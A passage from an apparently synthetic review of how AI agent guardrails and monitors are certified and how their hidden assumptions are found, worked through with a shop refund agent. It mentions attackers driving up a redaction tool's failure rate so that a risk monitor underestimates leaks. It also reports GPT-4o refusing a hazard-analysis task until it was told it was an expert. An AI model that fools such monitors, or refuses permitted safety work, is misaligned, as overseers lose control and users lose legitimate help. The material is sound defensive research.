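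That last step makes the claim nearly true by definition. The argument supports making three checks at three times, but one program could make all of them. Separate layers do have a practical advantage, since an auditor can test each one and estimate its probability.

It is doubtful that agents without a body need three separate layers. The proof assumes some chance of an unsafe movement when conditions are within the operational design domain, but a refund involves no movement. The database command that checks an order's refund total and updates it in one step combines the operational and functional layers. Separating these layers would reopen the gap between the check and the payment.

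The user layer isn't fully separate for the shop either, because whether its policy allows a refund depends on what the shop has already paid. Other software tasks may need more than three checks. For example, a payment that times out raises a question nobody could have answered beforehand. The right number of checks depends on when the relevant facts become available, and three seems reasonable for a robot.

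Bensalem and colleagues discuss four alternative views:

- **Learned safety:** Training might make an agent safe without separate layers. They see training as complementary and think it unlikely to replace contracts, because somebody still has to certify the result.
- **Yes-or-no guarantees:** They prefer these where possible but argue that a language model's randomness rules them out for a whole system. This is too strong for some properties. The shop's refund check, for example, doesn't depend on the model.
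- **Speed:** Three checks in sequence may be too slow for fast control, so they limit the proposal to agents that have time to plan.
- **Usefulness:** A layer that blocked everything would pass certification. They have no theory of how to balance safety against getting the job done.

### Contracts that allow for recovery

Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts*, applies probabilities to a whole session with one agent. A contract lists preconditions for starting, hard rules that the agent must never break, soft rules that it may break briefly, and ways to recover. An agent meets the contract with (p, δ, k)-satisfaction if, given the preconditions, two things each have probability at least *p*:

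- The agent keeps every hard rule throughout the session.
- Whenever the share of soft rules it keeps falls below 1 − δ, the share returns to at least that level within *k* steps.

Suppose the refund agent has ten soft rules about tone and clarity, with δ = 0.1 and k = 3. It may break one soft rule at any time, but if it breaks two, it has three steps to get back to one.

Recovering from violations can make a large difference. If an agent complies at each step with probability 0.99, independently, it gets through 100 steps without a violation only 37% of the time. If it also recovers from 95% of violations, the chance that any violation goes unrecovered is at most 100 × 0.01 × 0.05, or 5%. Recovery works for tone, because the agent can apologise and rephrase, but the agent can't take back a refund that has already gone out.

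Bhardwaj also bounds how far an agent drifts from its contract. The drift score *D* runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of broken rules with the difference between the agent's recent actions and a reference session. The model is

dD = (α − γD) dt + σ dW

Here α is the rate at which the agent drifts, γ is the strength of the correction, and the last term is random noise. Drift and correction balance at D = α/γ, the long-run average. If α = 0.02 and γ = 0.2, the score settles around 0.1. Bhardwaj emphasises the condition γ > α, but that only keeps the average below 1, the highest possible score.

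The experiments give limited support. In 420 sessions of financial advice with seven models, agents with a contract kept 97.3% of the hard rules on average, compared with 96.1% for agents without one. But the agents with a contract also broke about six soft rules per session, while those without one broke almost none. Bhardwaj attributes this difference to contracts making violations visible. However, the same evaluator later scored the sessions without contracts, so at face value the contract made agents break more soft rules.

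In longer sessions of 12 turns, drift was stable at first and then rose in the second half for all four models tested. With GPT-5.2, it was about 0.08 for eight turns and reached 0.17 by the twelfth. The scores stayed below 0.27 but had not settled, contrary to the prediction. Recovery succeeded 17% to 100% of the time, depending on the model.

The probability in this design depends on α and γ staying constant within a session and in future sessions. A longer conversation or a more persistent customer could change either. The probability also depends on the evaluator, which was a language model.

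### Probabilities inside a policy check

Solko-Breslin and colleagues start from systems such as FORGE, which apply logical rules to recorded facts. A rule may depend on whether a message contains confidential data, but a classifier can only estimate the probability that it does. Suppose the estimate is 45% for one message and 25% for another. A monitor that treats any probability below 50% as a no will let the agent send both, although the chance that at least one is confidential could be as high as 70%.

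Their method keeps the probabilities and calculates the worst case. In one example, an agent redacts file A, combines it with file B and sends the result to an outside company. File A is sensitive with probability 0.9, file B with probability 0.2, and redaction fails with probability 0.1. If the three were independent, the risk of a leak would be

0.9 × 0.1 + 0.2 − (0.9 × 0.1 × 0.2) = 0.272

But the redaction tool might fail only when file A is sensitive and file B isn't. The risk is then 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3. If the company blocks anything with a risk of 30% or more, assuming independence would lead it to release a file it should block.

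Finding the worst case exactly takes too long for large tasks, because the number of combinations doubles with each new fact. The method therefore tracks only single facts and pairs. Its estimate is "sound", meaning it can be higher than the true worst case but never lower.

In tests on 197 command-line tasks with a 50% risk limit, the method blocked every action above the limit and none below it. Yes-or-no thresholds and sampling that assumed independence each caught 70% of the actions above the limit. The method averaged about 0.2 seconds per task. However, Solko-Breslin and colleagues generated the classifier probabilities at random and defined a violation as a worst-case risk above the limit. The test therefore shows that the calculation works, but doesn't measure how many real leaks it would prevent.

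The guarantee assumes that attackers can't influence how often the tools fail. The paper states this assumption but doesn't test it. If an attacker writes a phone number in a form that the redaction tool always misses, the tool's failure rate rises from 0.1 to 1. The worst-case risk in the example then rises from 30% to 100%, but the monitor still calculates 30%.

The worst-case bound also adds up over long tasks. If an agent combines 50 files that each have a 2% chance of being sensitive, the bound reaches 100% and the monitor blocks the result. The method also needs a description of what each tool does to data, which nobody can write in advance for scripts that an agent creates as it works. *SafeCommit* (2026), which checks an agent's action against a list of possible states of the world, adds a separate term to its bound for states missing from the list, since better-calibrated probabilities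 don't help with those.

### Training on simulated consequences

A guardrail can also learn from what happens after each action. Pandya, Bland and colleagues, in *From Refusal to Recovery*, argue that refusing isn't always safe, since a car that stops steering may crash. They trained a small language model both to detect danger and to choose a safer action. Its training target is

V = max over strategies of (min over time of the safety margin)

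For a car, the safety margin is the distance to the nearest obstacle or road edge. *V* is the smallest margin the car will have if it takes the best available route. If *V* is negative, no strategy can prevent a crash, so the guardrail has to intervene while *V* is still positive.

In a simulated driving task, the trained guardrail reached the goal safely in 77% of runs. A version with direct access to the car's true position did so in 85%, and the best untrained language model in 40%. But the trained guardrail overestimated its ability to recover, and identified only 56% of the actions from which its recovery would fail.

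Pandya and colleagues also tried a shopping task in which the agent could remove only five items before checkout and had to stay under $50. From one cart worth $469.89, an unguarded agent removed the wrong items and ended at $118.98, while the guardrail got the total down to $40.94. The guardrail succeeded with seven of the eight starting carts, as did GPT-4o without special training, but eight carts are too few to give a reliable success rate.

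None of these success rates is a proved bound. They depend on the simulator predicting consequences correctly, and Pandya and colleagues acknowledge that many agent tasks have no such simulator. The rates also depend on how people behave. In another experiment, the guardrail could only advise a driver, played by a language model. The driver reached the goal safely in 64% of runs, but in 42% when it followed only advice that sounded urgent. A shop that trained a guardrail on simulated customers would risk a similar drop if its real customers behaved differently.

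## How can hidden assumptions be computed from a model?

People found the assumptions so far by thinking through what could go wrong, and people miss things. If engineers can describe a system precisely enough, a program can derive some of its assumptions. This is called assumption mining, and it can also start from data or documents. In Li and colleagues' formula, it means calculating *A* instead of guessing it.

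Most of the methods come from research on circuits, vehicles and satellites, where engineers already write such models.

### Starting from the system

A program that verifies a system usually needs a model of the system, a model of its environment, and the property to prove. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2017) argues that the environment is especially hard to model for AI systems. A device driver interacts with its environment through a fixed interface, so an engineer can let the environment do anything the interface allows. For a car in rush-hour traffic, nobody can list everything that matters. If the model let the other cars do anything, the verification program would also report crashes that could never happen.

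Their proposal is to analyse the system and work out which environments it can cope with. Seshia (2019), in *Introspective Environment Modeling*, turns this into a precise problem. Given a system S, a specification Φ and a model of what the sensors can report, find an assumption Ψ such that S satisfies

Ψ ⇒ Φ

in every environment consistent with the sensors. Ψ should also be as weak as possible. "No customer ever asks for a second refund" would protect the shop from paying twice, but "the refund tool pays at most once per order" is less demanding and protects it just as well. The weakest assumption is the least demanding one that still secures the guarantee. The weaker the assumption, the more situations the guarantee covers.

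Seshia adds that the system must be able to check Ψ with little computation while it runs, and that Ψ must fail well before Φ does, so that there is time to react. These requirements can conflict with keeping Ψ weak, and Seshia and colleagues accept that one may have to settle for a stronger assumption that a monitor can check.

In Seshia's example, a self-driving car travels at 20 metres per second beside a line of slower cars, any of which might pull out. It needs 40 metres to stop, for which Seshia allows 2 seconds. Cars farther ahead than that can't cause a collision. Two are closer, and the assumption limits their sideways speeds in metres per second:

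v_A < 1 and v_B < 0.5

Car B is farther away, so it has more time to drift into the lane and its limit is lower. The assumption covers only the few milliseconds until the next sensor reading, when the car calculates new limits.

The calculation contains a mistake that carries over into the assumption derived from it. A car that brakes steadily from 20 metres per second over 40 metres takes 4 seconds to stop, not 2. In that time car B could drift at 0.3 metres per second, within its limit, and still move 1.2 metres, more than the one-metre gap between the cars.

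### Repairing an impossible specification

Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jobstmann (2008), in *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis*, derive assumptions from a specification alone, before anyone has designed a system. They start with specifications that no system could meet. One of their examples is a device that receives requests and cancellations and issues grants, under two rules:

- Every request gets a grant at some later step.
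- After a cancellation or a grant, the device issues no grant in the next step.

If the environment cancels at every step, the device can never issue a grant, so the specification needs an assumption about cancellations. Assuming the environment never cancels would be enough, but a device built on that assumption could ignore the cancel signal.

A more reasonable candidate is "whenever there is a request, that step or a later one has no cancellation", but this is too weak. The environment can make a request without cancelling, make a second request while the device grants the first, and then cancel forever. This satisfies the assumption, but the second request never gets a grant. One of the infinitely many assumptions that do work is that after each request, there is a later step with either a grant or no cancellation.

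To find one automatically, Chatterjee and colleagues treat the specification as a game on a graph, in which the system and the environment take turns to move. The system wins if the play satisfies the specification. The method has two steps:

1. Find all the positions from which the two players could still satisfy the specification by cooperating. Forbid every environment move that leaves this region. This is the smallest set of forbidden moves that does the job without also restricting the system.
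2. Add fairness conditions to some of the remaining environment moves. A fairness condition says that if the play keeps returning to a position for ever, the environment must keep choosing a certain move there. Start with a condition on every environment move, then drop them one at a time as long as the system can still win.

For the refund agent, the first step would forbid the payment provider from paying the same refund twice. The second might require the provider to eventually pay any valid request it keeps receiving.

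The second step doesn't always find the smallest set of fairness conditions. Finding the smallest set is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows an efficient method for all cases. Instead, the step removes conditions one at a time until no more can be removed, though a different set may be smaller. To test each set, the method replaces the fair choices with random ones, because a random choice repeated forever will take every option infinitely often with probability 1.

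There may also be no single weakest assumption. Suppose the agent must confirm a refund with the customer by either email or phone, and can't switch between them. Assuming that the customer eventually answers email is enough, and so is assuming that they eventually answer the phone, because the agent can then use that channel. Assuming only that the customer eventually answers one or the other is not enough, because the agent doesn't know which to choose. Any assumption weaker than both of the first two would have to allow customers who answer only email and customers who answer only the phone, so it would fail too.

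*Computing Adequately Permissive Assumptions for Synthesis* (Anand, Mallik and colleagues, 2023) gives an algorithm for finding an assumption that keeps every course of events in which the specification holds, rather than the smallest assumption. The algorithm builds the assumption from three kinds of condition, which require the environment to avoid a move altogether, to make a move only finitely often, or to keep choosing from a group of moves if the chance keeps coming up. It needs at most about *n*⁴ steps for a game with *n* positions. In both methods, the system must not be able to make the assumption false by its own actions, since it could then satisfy the formula without doing its job.

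Fairness conditions are hard to monitor because they require something to happen eventually, and no finite record can show that it never will. A provider that hasn't paid after a month might still pay tomorrow. The shop would have to set a deadline, such as three days, which is a stronger assumption. Seshia's requirement of early warning is stricter still. He describes a car that has to follow another car and hand control to its driver when it can't follow. A third car can block its view and its path within two steps, so an alarm raised only when that happens would come too late for the driver.

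### Splitting the known from the unknown

Sometimes engineers understand every part of a system except one, such as a neural network. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) shows how to calculate what the known parts need from the unknown one. It applies the method to an experimental system that steers an aeroplane along a taxiway. A neural network called TaxiNet uses a camera image to estimate the plane's heading and its distance from the centre line. A simple controller then steers the plane left, right or straight ahead. The plane must stay within 8 metres of the line and within 35 degrees of its direction.

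The known part is the controller and the plane's movement, and the unknown part is the camera and the network. Păsăreanu and colleagues first checked that the known part is safe if the estimates are always right. They then let the estimates take any value and calculated the assumption in five steps:

1. Combine the model of the known part with an error state for any violation, and hide everything except the signals that pass between the two parts.
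2. Work backwards from the error state. If the known part could reach it from some state without the unknown part being able to prevent it, mark that state as an error too.
3. Merge states that look the same from outside. If one of the merged states is an error, treat them all as errors.
4. Allow any behaviour that the known part never gives rise to, since it can do no harm.
5. Delete the error state and every move into it. The remaining moves are the assumption.

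If the assumption covers both the true positions and the estimates, it is the weakest possible. Within the model, every network that satisfies it keeps the plane safe, and every network that violates it can lead to an error. The assumption doesn't require the network to be accurate. For example, when the plane is far to the right and pointing further right, three of the nine possible estimates are acceptable because all three make the controller turn left.

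A monitor on a real plane can't use this assumption, because it doesn't know the plane's true position, only the network's estimates of it. Păsăreanu and colleagues therefore calculated a second assumption about the estimates alone. It is stricter because it must rule out any sequence of estimates that could be dangerous for some true position.

The computed assumptions had far fewer states than the model of the known part. With nine possible estimates, the model had 99 states and the assumption had seven. With 303 estimates, the model had 92,709 states and the assumption had 301, and the calculation took 82 seconds.

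But the plane would often stop. Păsăreanu and colleagues measured TaxiNet's errors on 11,108 images and calculated the probability that it would violate the second assumption during a run. This probability approached 1 as runs got longer, though more slowly for a more accurate version of the network. After a violation, the monitor aborts the run before the plane can leave the taxiway. The guarantee therefore holds within the model, but the plane would almost certainly not finish a long enough trip.

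### Learning from simulations

These methods need a model with a finite number of states, which doesn't suit systems with continuous quantities such as speed. Gaaloul, Menghi and colleagues (2021), in *Combining Genetic Programming and Model Checking to Generate Environment Assumptions*, use simulations instead. Their tool, EPIcuRus, works on models written in Simulink, a common engineering language. It first checks that the requirement holds for some inputs and fails for others, since otherwise there is nothing to learn. It then repeats three steps:

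1. Run simulations with many different inputs and record which ones satisfy the requirement.
2. Learn a condition on the inputs that separates the passes from the failures.
3. Ask a model checker, a program that searches for violations exhaustively, whether the requirement always holds under that condition.

For the second step, the tool uses genetic programming, which starts with random formulas and repeatedly combines and alters the best ones. An earlier version used decision trees, which could only compare one input at a time with a fixed number.

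Gaaloul and colleagues call an assumption sound if the requirement holds whenever the assumption does. An assumption is more informative if it allows more inputs, so the most informative sound assumption is the weakest one. But allowing more inputs risks making the assumption unsound. For one model of a pair of water tanks, the requirement held when an input was below 0.58 or at least 2. Genetic programming once produced "at most 0.5855 or at least 2.0065", which is nearly right but unsound because it allows inputs from 0.58 to 0.5855. Random search produced "at least 2.0259", which is sound but excludes every input below 0.58.

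The industrial test was ESAIL, a small satellite for monitoring ships, built by the company LuxSpace. The full model was too complex for the model checker, so the researchers examined the component that controls which way the satellite points. One requirement was that it should apply almost no turning force when the satellite is already pointing the right way. The requirement failed for some inputs, and the engineers helped to work out why. The component needed an assumption with ten terms, dominated by two of them:

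−1 ≤ 783.3 ω_x − 332.6 ω_y + (eight smaller terms) ≤ 1

Here ω_x and ω_y are the satellite's estimated rotation speeds around two axes. Writing this down by hand already revealed mistakes in the design documents.

EPIcuRus then ran 100 times with settings that favoured informative assumptions. The two dominant terms each appeared in 59 to 88 of the results, depending on the term and the inequality. Their coefficients were rough, and where the true value was 783.3, the average error was 679 in one inequality and 256 in the other. The model checker couldn't prove any of the 100 assumptions sound, nor could it determine whether the engineers' own assumption was. The engineers still found the results useful because they showed which inputs mattered most.

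With settings that favoured simpler formulas, 16 of 100 runs produced an assumption that the model checker could prove, or about one for every six hours of computing. These assumptions were roughly that the requirement holds when the satellite is rotating slowly. Gaaloul and colleagues give a condition of this form, ω_x + ω_y ≤ 0.0011, which allows only about 2% of the combinations of the two speeds in the tested range. The engineers' assumption, reduced to its two dominant terms, allows about 43%. A monitor that used the simple condition would therefore raise many false alarms.

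The tool also counts an assumption as "proved" if the model checker finds no violation up to a time limit, so a violation could still occur later.

### How much deviation a system tolerates

One can also start with an expected environment and ask how far it could change before the guarantee fails. Meira-Góes, Dardik and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Environmental Envelopes of Discrete Systems*, describe the environment as a set of states with moves between them. A deviation *d* is a set of extra moves. The system C tolerates it if

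E_d ‖ C ⊨ P

where E_d is the environment with the extra moves added, ‖ means that the two run together, and P is the safety property. They consider only additions because taking moves away from the environment can't make a safe system unsafe.

The safe envelope consists of the largest tolerable deviations, meaning that adding any other move to one of them would risk a violation. Several deviations can qualify, because two extra moves may each be harmless alone but dangerous together. The designer can exclude physically impossible deviations.

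The main example is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine whose software faults gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, several of them fatal. The machine could fire an electron beam or a much stronger X-ray beam. For X-rays, a turntable had to move a part called the flattener into the beam's path. The safety property is that the flattener is in place whenever the machine fires an X-ray.

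In the model, the nurse types "x" for X-rays or "e" for electrons, presses Enter, waits for the message "beam ready", and presses "b" to fire. If the nurse always does this, a model checker confirms that the Therac-25 is safe. It confirms the same for the Therac-20, an earlier machine with no such record of injuries, so ordinary verification does not distinguish the two machines.

The envelopes do differ. The Therac-20 tolerates everything that the Therac-25 tolerates and more. Its largest deviation has 26 extra moves, compared with 21 for the Therac-25. Among the behaviour that only the Therac-20 tolerates is an ordinary correction:

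1. The nurse types "e" by mistake and may press Enter.
2. She presses the up arrow to go back and types "x".
3. She presses Enter and then "b".

On the Therac-25, the beam can switch to X-rays before the turntable has finished moving. If the nurse is quick, the machine fires an X-ray without the flattener in place. The Therac-20 had hardware interlocks that prevented this, but the manufacturer left them out of the Therac-25 to save money. In their model, Meira-Góes and colleagues fixed the problem in software by making the terminal ignore all keys after "beam ready" until the turntable is in position. The repaired Therac-25 tolerated exactly the same deviations as the Therac-20.

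The unsafe machine passed verification because of an unstated assumption that the nurse never corrects a typing mistake. The comparison is more impressive as an explanation than as a discovery, because the researchers built the model from published accounts of the accidents and already knew that the up arrow mattered. If they had left that key out of the model, the calculated envelope could not have included it.

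The method found similar gaps in other devices. A model of a pain-medicine pump tolerated nurses changing the settings but not someone unplugging it during treatment. A voting machine was safe only if voters confirmed their choice before leaving the booth. If they didn't, a corrupt official could go in and change the vote, as happened in an election fraud in the United States.

The calculation can be slow, because the number of possible deviations doubles with each extra move. For the Therac-25, the basic algorithm hadn't finished after five minutes. A version that skips redundant cases took about five seconds, but the model of the machine had only 21 states and the model of the nurse had five.

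### Mining an assumption for the refund agent

The refund agent's core is small enough to work out by hand. *Soteria* (2026) usefully describes an agent as a language model, a set of tools, the state of the environment and a set of specifications. Each tool has a precondition, which a call must satisfy, and a postcondition, which describes the result. Under *Soteria*'s definition, a run conforms if it satisfies the specifications and every call satisfies its precondition. The definition doesn't require the tools to fulfill their postconditions, so a mined assumption could cover that.

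Take one $80 order that is due a full refund. The guardrail allows an $80 refund only if the shop's record shows that none has been paid. The property to protect is that the customer never gets more than $80. The language model may request the refund as often as it likes. The payment service is the unknown part, and it can respond to each call in four ways:

| Response | Money moves? | Service reports | Shop's record afterwards |
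|---|---|---|---|
| Honest success | Yes | Paid | $80 |
| Honest failure | No | Failed | $0 |
| Hidden payment | Yes | Failed | $0 |
| False success | No | Paid | $80 |

The order's state is a pair of numbers: the refund on record and the amount the customer has received. It starts at ($0, $0).

1. **Find the error.** The error is any state in which the customer has received $160.
2. **Work backwards.** Only a call that the guardrail allows can lead to the error, so the record must show $0 while the customer already has $80. That is the state ($0, $80).
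3. **Find the way in.** From the start, only a hidden payment leads to ($0, $80).
4. **Forbid the fewest moves.** In the state ($0, $80), the service must not pay again. All its other moves are safe.

The mined assumption is: *after a hidden payment, the service never pays for that order again.*

Most people would probably have written the assumption as "the service never reports a failure when it has paid". That is also enough, but it's stronger than necessary, and the shop can't rely on it because replies sometimes get lost. The weaker assumption allows for lost replies. A provider satisfies it by honouring an idempotency key, as long as every attempt at this refund carries the same key.

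The guardrail also tolerates false successes. In the terms of Meira-Góes and colleagues, adding false successes to an honest payment service doesn't break the property, but adding hidden payments does. The property only limits overpayment, so it can hold while the customer is still waiting for $80. If the shop also requires that the customer eventually gets the money, the service must never report a false success, and it needs a fairness condition that stops it from failing forever.

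As with the aeroplane, a monitor may not see the true state. If it sees only the service's replies, it can't distinguish a refund that failed from one that was paid but reported as failed. After one "failed" reply, any further call might pay a second time, so the monitor has to block all refunds on the order until somebody checks with the provider. Shivakumar and colleagues designed a similar rule into their monitor, which uses up a permission before the tool runs.

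### Open-ended agents

The refund model has only a few states because somebody decided what to leave out. It has one order, one chat and one way to pay. A clerk with a refund button or a second chat about the same order can also lead to a double refund, but the model contains neither, so the mined assumption doesn't cover them. Seshia distinguishes between not knowing the value of a quantity, not knowing how it changes, and not knowing that it exists. Simulation or measurement can help with the first two, but in the third case the model has no variable for the assumption to refer to. This problem comes up constantly with a general-purpose agent that can browse the web and install software.

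The language model is another difficulty. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) treats it as an adversary that might do anything, as does the refund example. This works for a limit that code can enforce, but not for a requirement such as "the agent gives the customer correct advice", since an adversary can always give bad advice. The weakest assumption that guarantees this requirement is that the model gives correct advice, which is obvious without any calculation. *Lean4Agent* (2026), which verifies agents' workflows before they run, assumes that each step by the language model can achieve its stated result if its preconditions hold. The workflow may then be provably correct, but the proof only assumes that the model's steps, which are the least reliable part, can succeed.

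Mining also needs a formal property to start from, but people give agents instructions in ordinary language. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, found that automatic translations into formal rules usually have correct syntax but often the wrong meaning. An assumption mined from a mistranslated rule would protect the wrong thing. Some requirements can't be translated at all. In *Lean4Agent*'s workflows, a language model had to judge 158 of 1,460 conditions, such as whether there was enough evidence that a program fix was complete.

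A correct formal rule may still refer to uncertain facts, such as the classifier estimates that Solko-Breslin and colleagues work with. The methods above work backwards from error states, and they assume that a state either is an error or isn't. When a rule depends on a probability, it isn't clear which states to start from.

EPIcuRus learns from runs and doesn't need to know every state in advance, but it still checks its results against a complete model, and its simulations are fast. One run of the satellite component took 0.9 seconds, and each search used 3,000 tests. An agent's session can take minutes and cost money, and it needs a simulated user, whose behaviour may differ from that of real customers. Without a model checker, the learned condition would only summarise the sessions that somebody had run.

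These methods are therefore most useful for narrow parts of an agent's work where a mistake could do serious harm and only a few events are possible, such as payments, deletions and changes of access. For example, a shop that can't model its customers' behavior can still model its refund tool.

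## How can assumptions be found when there is no model?

Nobody has a usable model of a shop's customers, staff and suppliers, or of everything a language model might do with its tools. To find the assumptions behind a shop agent's guardrail without such a model, engineers can question people, read documents, have the agent itself look for problems, or study traces of past sessions.

### Asking people what could go wrong

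System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a safety method, common in aviation, that puts these questions to people in a fixed order. *RL-STPA* (2026), which adapts it to systems that learn by trial and error, credits it to the safety engineer Nancy Leveson. Its central idea is that accidents come from inadequate control and not only from broken parts. For the refund agent, the five steps could go like this:

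1. List the losses and hazards. One loss is paying money the shop doesn't owe. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) defines a hazard as a state of the system that leads to a loss under worst-case conditions. Here, one hazard is that an order can still be refunded after the customer has got the money back. An honest customer might never take advantage of that, but the analysis assumes the worst one.
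2. Draw the control structure, which shows who controls what and what information comes back. The clerk instructs the agent, the agent requests a refund, the guardrail allows it and the provider pays. The provider's reply updates the order record, which the guardrail reads before the next refund. The drawing should also include anyone else who can return the money, such as staff with a back-office refund button and the customer's bank, which can reverse a disputed card payment.
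3. Find the unsafe control actions. For each action, the team asks when it would be dangerous to take it, to leave it out, to take it at the wrong time, or to stop it too soon or continue it too long. A refund is unsafe if the customer already has the money.
4. Look for causes. The team asks why the guardrail might allow that refund even though its code is correct.
5. Write requirements that prevent the unsafe actions.

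The fourth step is the one that reveals assumptions, because the guardrail relies on each cause being absent.

| Why the guardrail might allow a second refund | What it assumes |
|---|---|
| The provider paid the first refund but reported a failure | The provider won't pay again for the same refund |
| A clerk used the back-office button | The button updates the record that the guardrail reads |
| The bank has already reversed the payment | The same record shows disputed payments |

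The last assumption was missing from the hand-worked model of the refund agent, which included only one way for money to reach the customer. STPA prompts the team to ask who else can return the money, but someone on the team has to know about card disputes to answer. The shop should therefore include the person who deals with the bank in the analysis.

### From hazards to rules that code can enforce

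Doshi and colleagues adapt STPA to agents and apply it to their calendar agent, which can list events, update them and send emails. They start with the people affected and what each of them values. The user values privacy, so one loss is a leak of private information. Other people at a meeting value timely news, so another loss is hearing late about a change. The next step is to ask which behaviour could cause each loss and which losses are worth preventing. This leads to two requirements:

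- Emails about an event contain only essential details, and no private reasons for a change unless the user authorises it.
- When the agent changes an event, it promptly tells everyone else attending.

Code can't judge what is "essential" or "prompt", so Doshi and colleagues turn the requirements into a rule about data flow and a rule about tool order:

- An event's details are private to anyone not attending it, and anything derived from them is at least as private. An email must not contain data that is private with respect to its recipient. The user can confirm or change the privacy labels.
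- Every call to `update_event` must be directly followed by one `send_email` to each attendee.

The first rule keeps the user's medical appointment out of the email to a colleague, who isn't attending it. The second ensures the colleague hears about the moved meeting.

They tested the approach in Alloy, a modelling tool that checks every possible run up to a set length. Alloy quickly found leaks without the rules but none with them. Under the rules, the agent could still reschedule a meeting and notify people. But the test used a small model with labels supplied, not a working agent.

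Their version of STPA also leaves out the control structure and the search for causes. It therefore produces rules for the agent but doesn't list what those rules assume, for example that the attendee list is up to date.

The rules can also conflict. Doshi and colleagues suggest, as one cautious option, blocking email once the agent has listed the user's events. But the agent can read the calendar only by listing events, so this could also block the emails that the second rule requires.

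### Automating the analysis

STPA normally takes experienced analysts a lot of time. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) proposes that a language model do part of the work, with people overseeing the critical steps. Hong and colleagues used a tool from that project, running on GPT-5, to extend the policy for their medical-records agent. They automated the main steps to keep their own views from biasing the policy, so no expert judged the results along the way.

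| Step | Requirements left |
|---|---|
| Run the automated analysis | 5,138 |
| Take a random 4% | 205 |
| Group similar ones and have a model merge them | 77 |
| Take a random sample | 20 |
| Split those that contain several rules | 43 |
| Remove duplicates | 38 |

Reviewing the candidates is harder than generating them. At one minute each, a person would need almost 86 hours to read all 5,138. Merging cut the number of requirements from 205 to 77, but it saved less work than that because many of the merged requirements contained several rules. If the 20 sampled requirements are typical, all 77 would contain about 146 separate rules.

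Many of the results were also unusable. Hong and colleagues combined the 38 requirements with 50 that GPT-5.2 had written directly from a description of the agent, and judged 31 of the 88 to be out of scope. These stated a fact instead of a rule, required something the agent couldn't control, or were invented and impossible with the available tools.

Random sampling made sense for their research question, the share of requirements that code could enforce, but it would be a bad way to make a hospital's agent safe. If only one of the 5,138 candidates described a fatal mix-up between patients, a 4% sample would miss it 96% of the time.

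The tool that does the analysis can fail too. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to such tools and finds hazards such as unlogged model calls, reports that go out with unresolved errors, and a tampered system description that steers the analysis. An honest mistake in the description could also do damage. If the shop forgot to mention the back-office button, the tool could produce thousands of requirements, none of which cover that button.

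### Reading documents

Sometimes people have already written the assumptions down, but not in one place. Li and colleagues collected 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees from 104 papers on cyber-physical systems published between 2014 and 2024.

They searched for "assume" and for phrases such as "given", "subject to", "provided that" and "holds when", because authors often state a condition without calling it an assumption. For each assumption, they recorded the original passage, a paraphrase, an attempt at a formula, the guarantee it supports, and what the paper said would happen if the assumption failed.

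They organised this material with a method from the social sciences called grounded theory, in which the categories come from the data. It has three stages:

1. In open coding, they marked the relevant passages.
2. In axial coding, they developed a shared set of tags, 14 for assumptions and nine for guarantees, and revised it until new passages fitted.
3. In selective coding, they grouped the assumption tags into four categories.

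An assumption could have several tags, and there were 637 in total. Two people coded a sample of 10–20% to check that they agreed. The table shows the results, with an invented example from the shop for each category.

| Category | Share of tags | Example from the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Modelling | 53.8% | The refund tool pays the amount in the call |
| External constraints | 19.0% | The provider has no outage during a refund |
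| Physical, including timing and starting state | 18.7% | The record updates before the next check |
| Sensing and perception | 8.5% | The record shows what the customer really paid |

Li and colleagues conclude that papers under-report assumptions about sensing and perception, even when their safety guarantees depend on accurate measurements. Papers also seldom state what they assume about a neural network, and usually treat it like any other mathematical function. They often express uncertainty as a fixed limit with no probability attached. Many of the safety guarantees hold only from certain starting states.

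These figures describe what authors wrote, which may differ from what engineers check in practice. Li and colleagues acknowledge that page limits could explain some omissions, and that their broadest tag, for how a system is simplified into a model, may include assumptions that belonged under other tags.

The survey also left out papers from human interaction and security research. Its external constraints include human behaviour and attacks, but each of those tags made up less than 6% of the total. A shop that used the four categories as a checklist could classify assumptions about dishonest customers, tired clerks and attackers, but would find relatively few examples of them.

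For agents, the documents to search include prompts and tool definitions. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) presents AgentPex, which uses a language model to extract rules about an agent's output, the order of its steps and the arguments of its tool calls. The model is told to extract only rules the text states directly, and to return nothing if there are none. This discourages it from inventing rules, but also excludes unstated assumptions. If the prompt contains the shop's refund rule, AgentPex could extract the requirement that refunds above $50 be approved, but not the unwritten assumption that the provider pays only once.

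Laws and regulations are another possible source. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* lists extracting formal rules from privacy and financial regulations as an open problem, and recommends that experts check the translations.

### Having the agent look for trouble

Chen and Cong (2025), in *AGENTGUARD*, had an agent search for dangerous ways to combine its own tools. The language model that plans the agent's actions already knows what the tools do and has permission to run them. It is also likely to suggest sequences that the agent could really produce. The process has four phases:

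1. The planner lists its tools and describes sequences of calls that could cause harm.
2. It writes a test for each sequence and runs it in a controlled environment to see whether the harm occurs.
3. A language model works out the cause and writes a rule to block it.
4. The planner runs the test again with the rule in place.

Running the tests shows which of the planner's plausible suggestions are real dangers. In a shop, the planner might suggest changing the card on file and then issuing a refund. The test would show whether the money reached the new card. If it did, the refund guarantee relied on the assumption that the agent couldn't change the card.

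Chen and Cong tried this on Aider, a coding agent, with GPT-4o as the planner. The model refused to help until they told it that it was also an expert in the task. It also invented dangers involving tools that the agent didn't have, such as a program for logging in to other computers. Asking it to list its real tools first reduced this problem. The tests then mostly ran without errors.

Writing the rules was much harder. They had to be in the language of SELinux, a security system for Linux, and GPT-4o kept referring to file labels that didn't exist. Only a few rules could be applied and passed the final phase. Newer models may write better rules. The experiment was a hackathon project with one agent and one model, so it shows only that the process can work.

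The method also depends on the planner knowing enough about security and reporting what it finds, both of which Chen and Cong list as assumptions. A planner that overlooks a danger during normal work may overlook it in the search too. Passing the final phase doesn't prove that a rule is complete, because the agent might cause the same harm through a different sequence. A test environment also can't reveal that the real payment provider behaves differently from the simulated one.

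### Learning from traces

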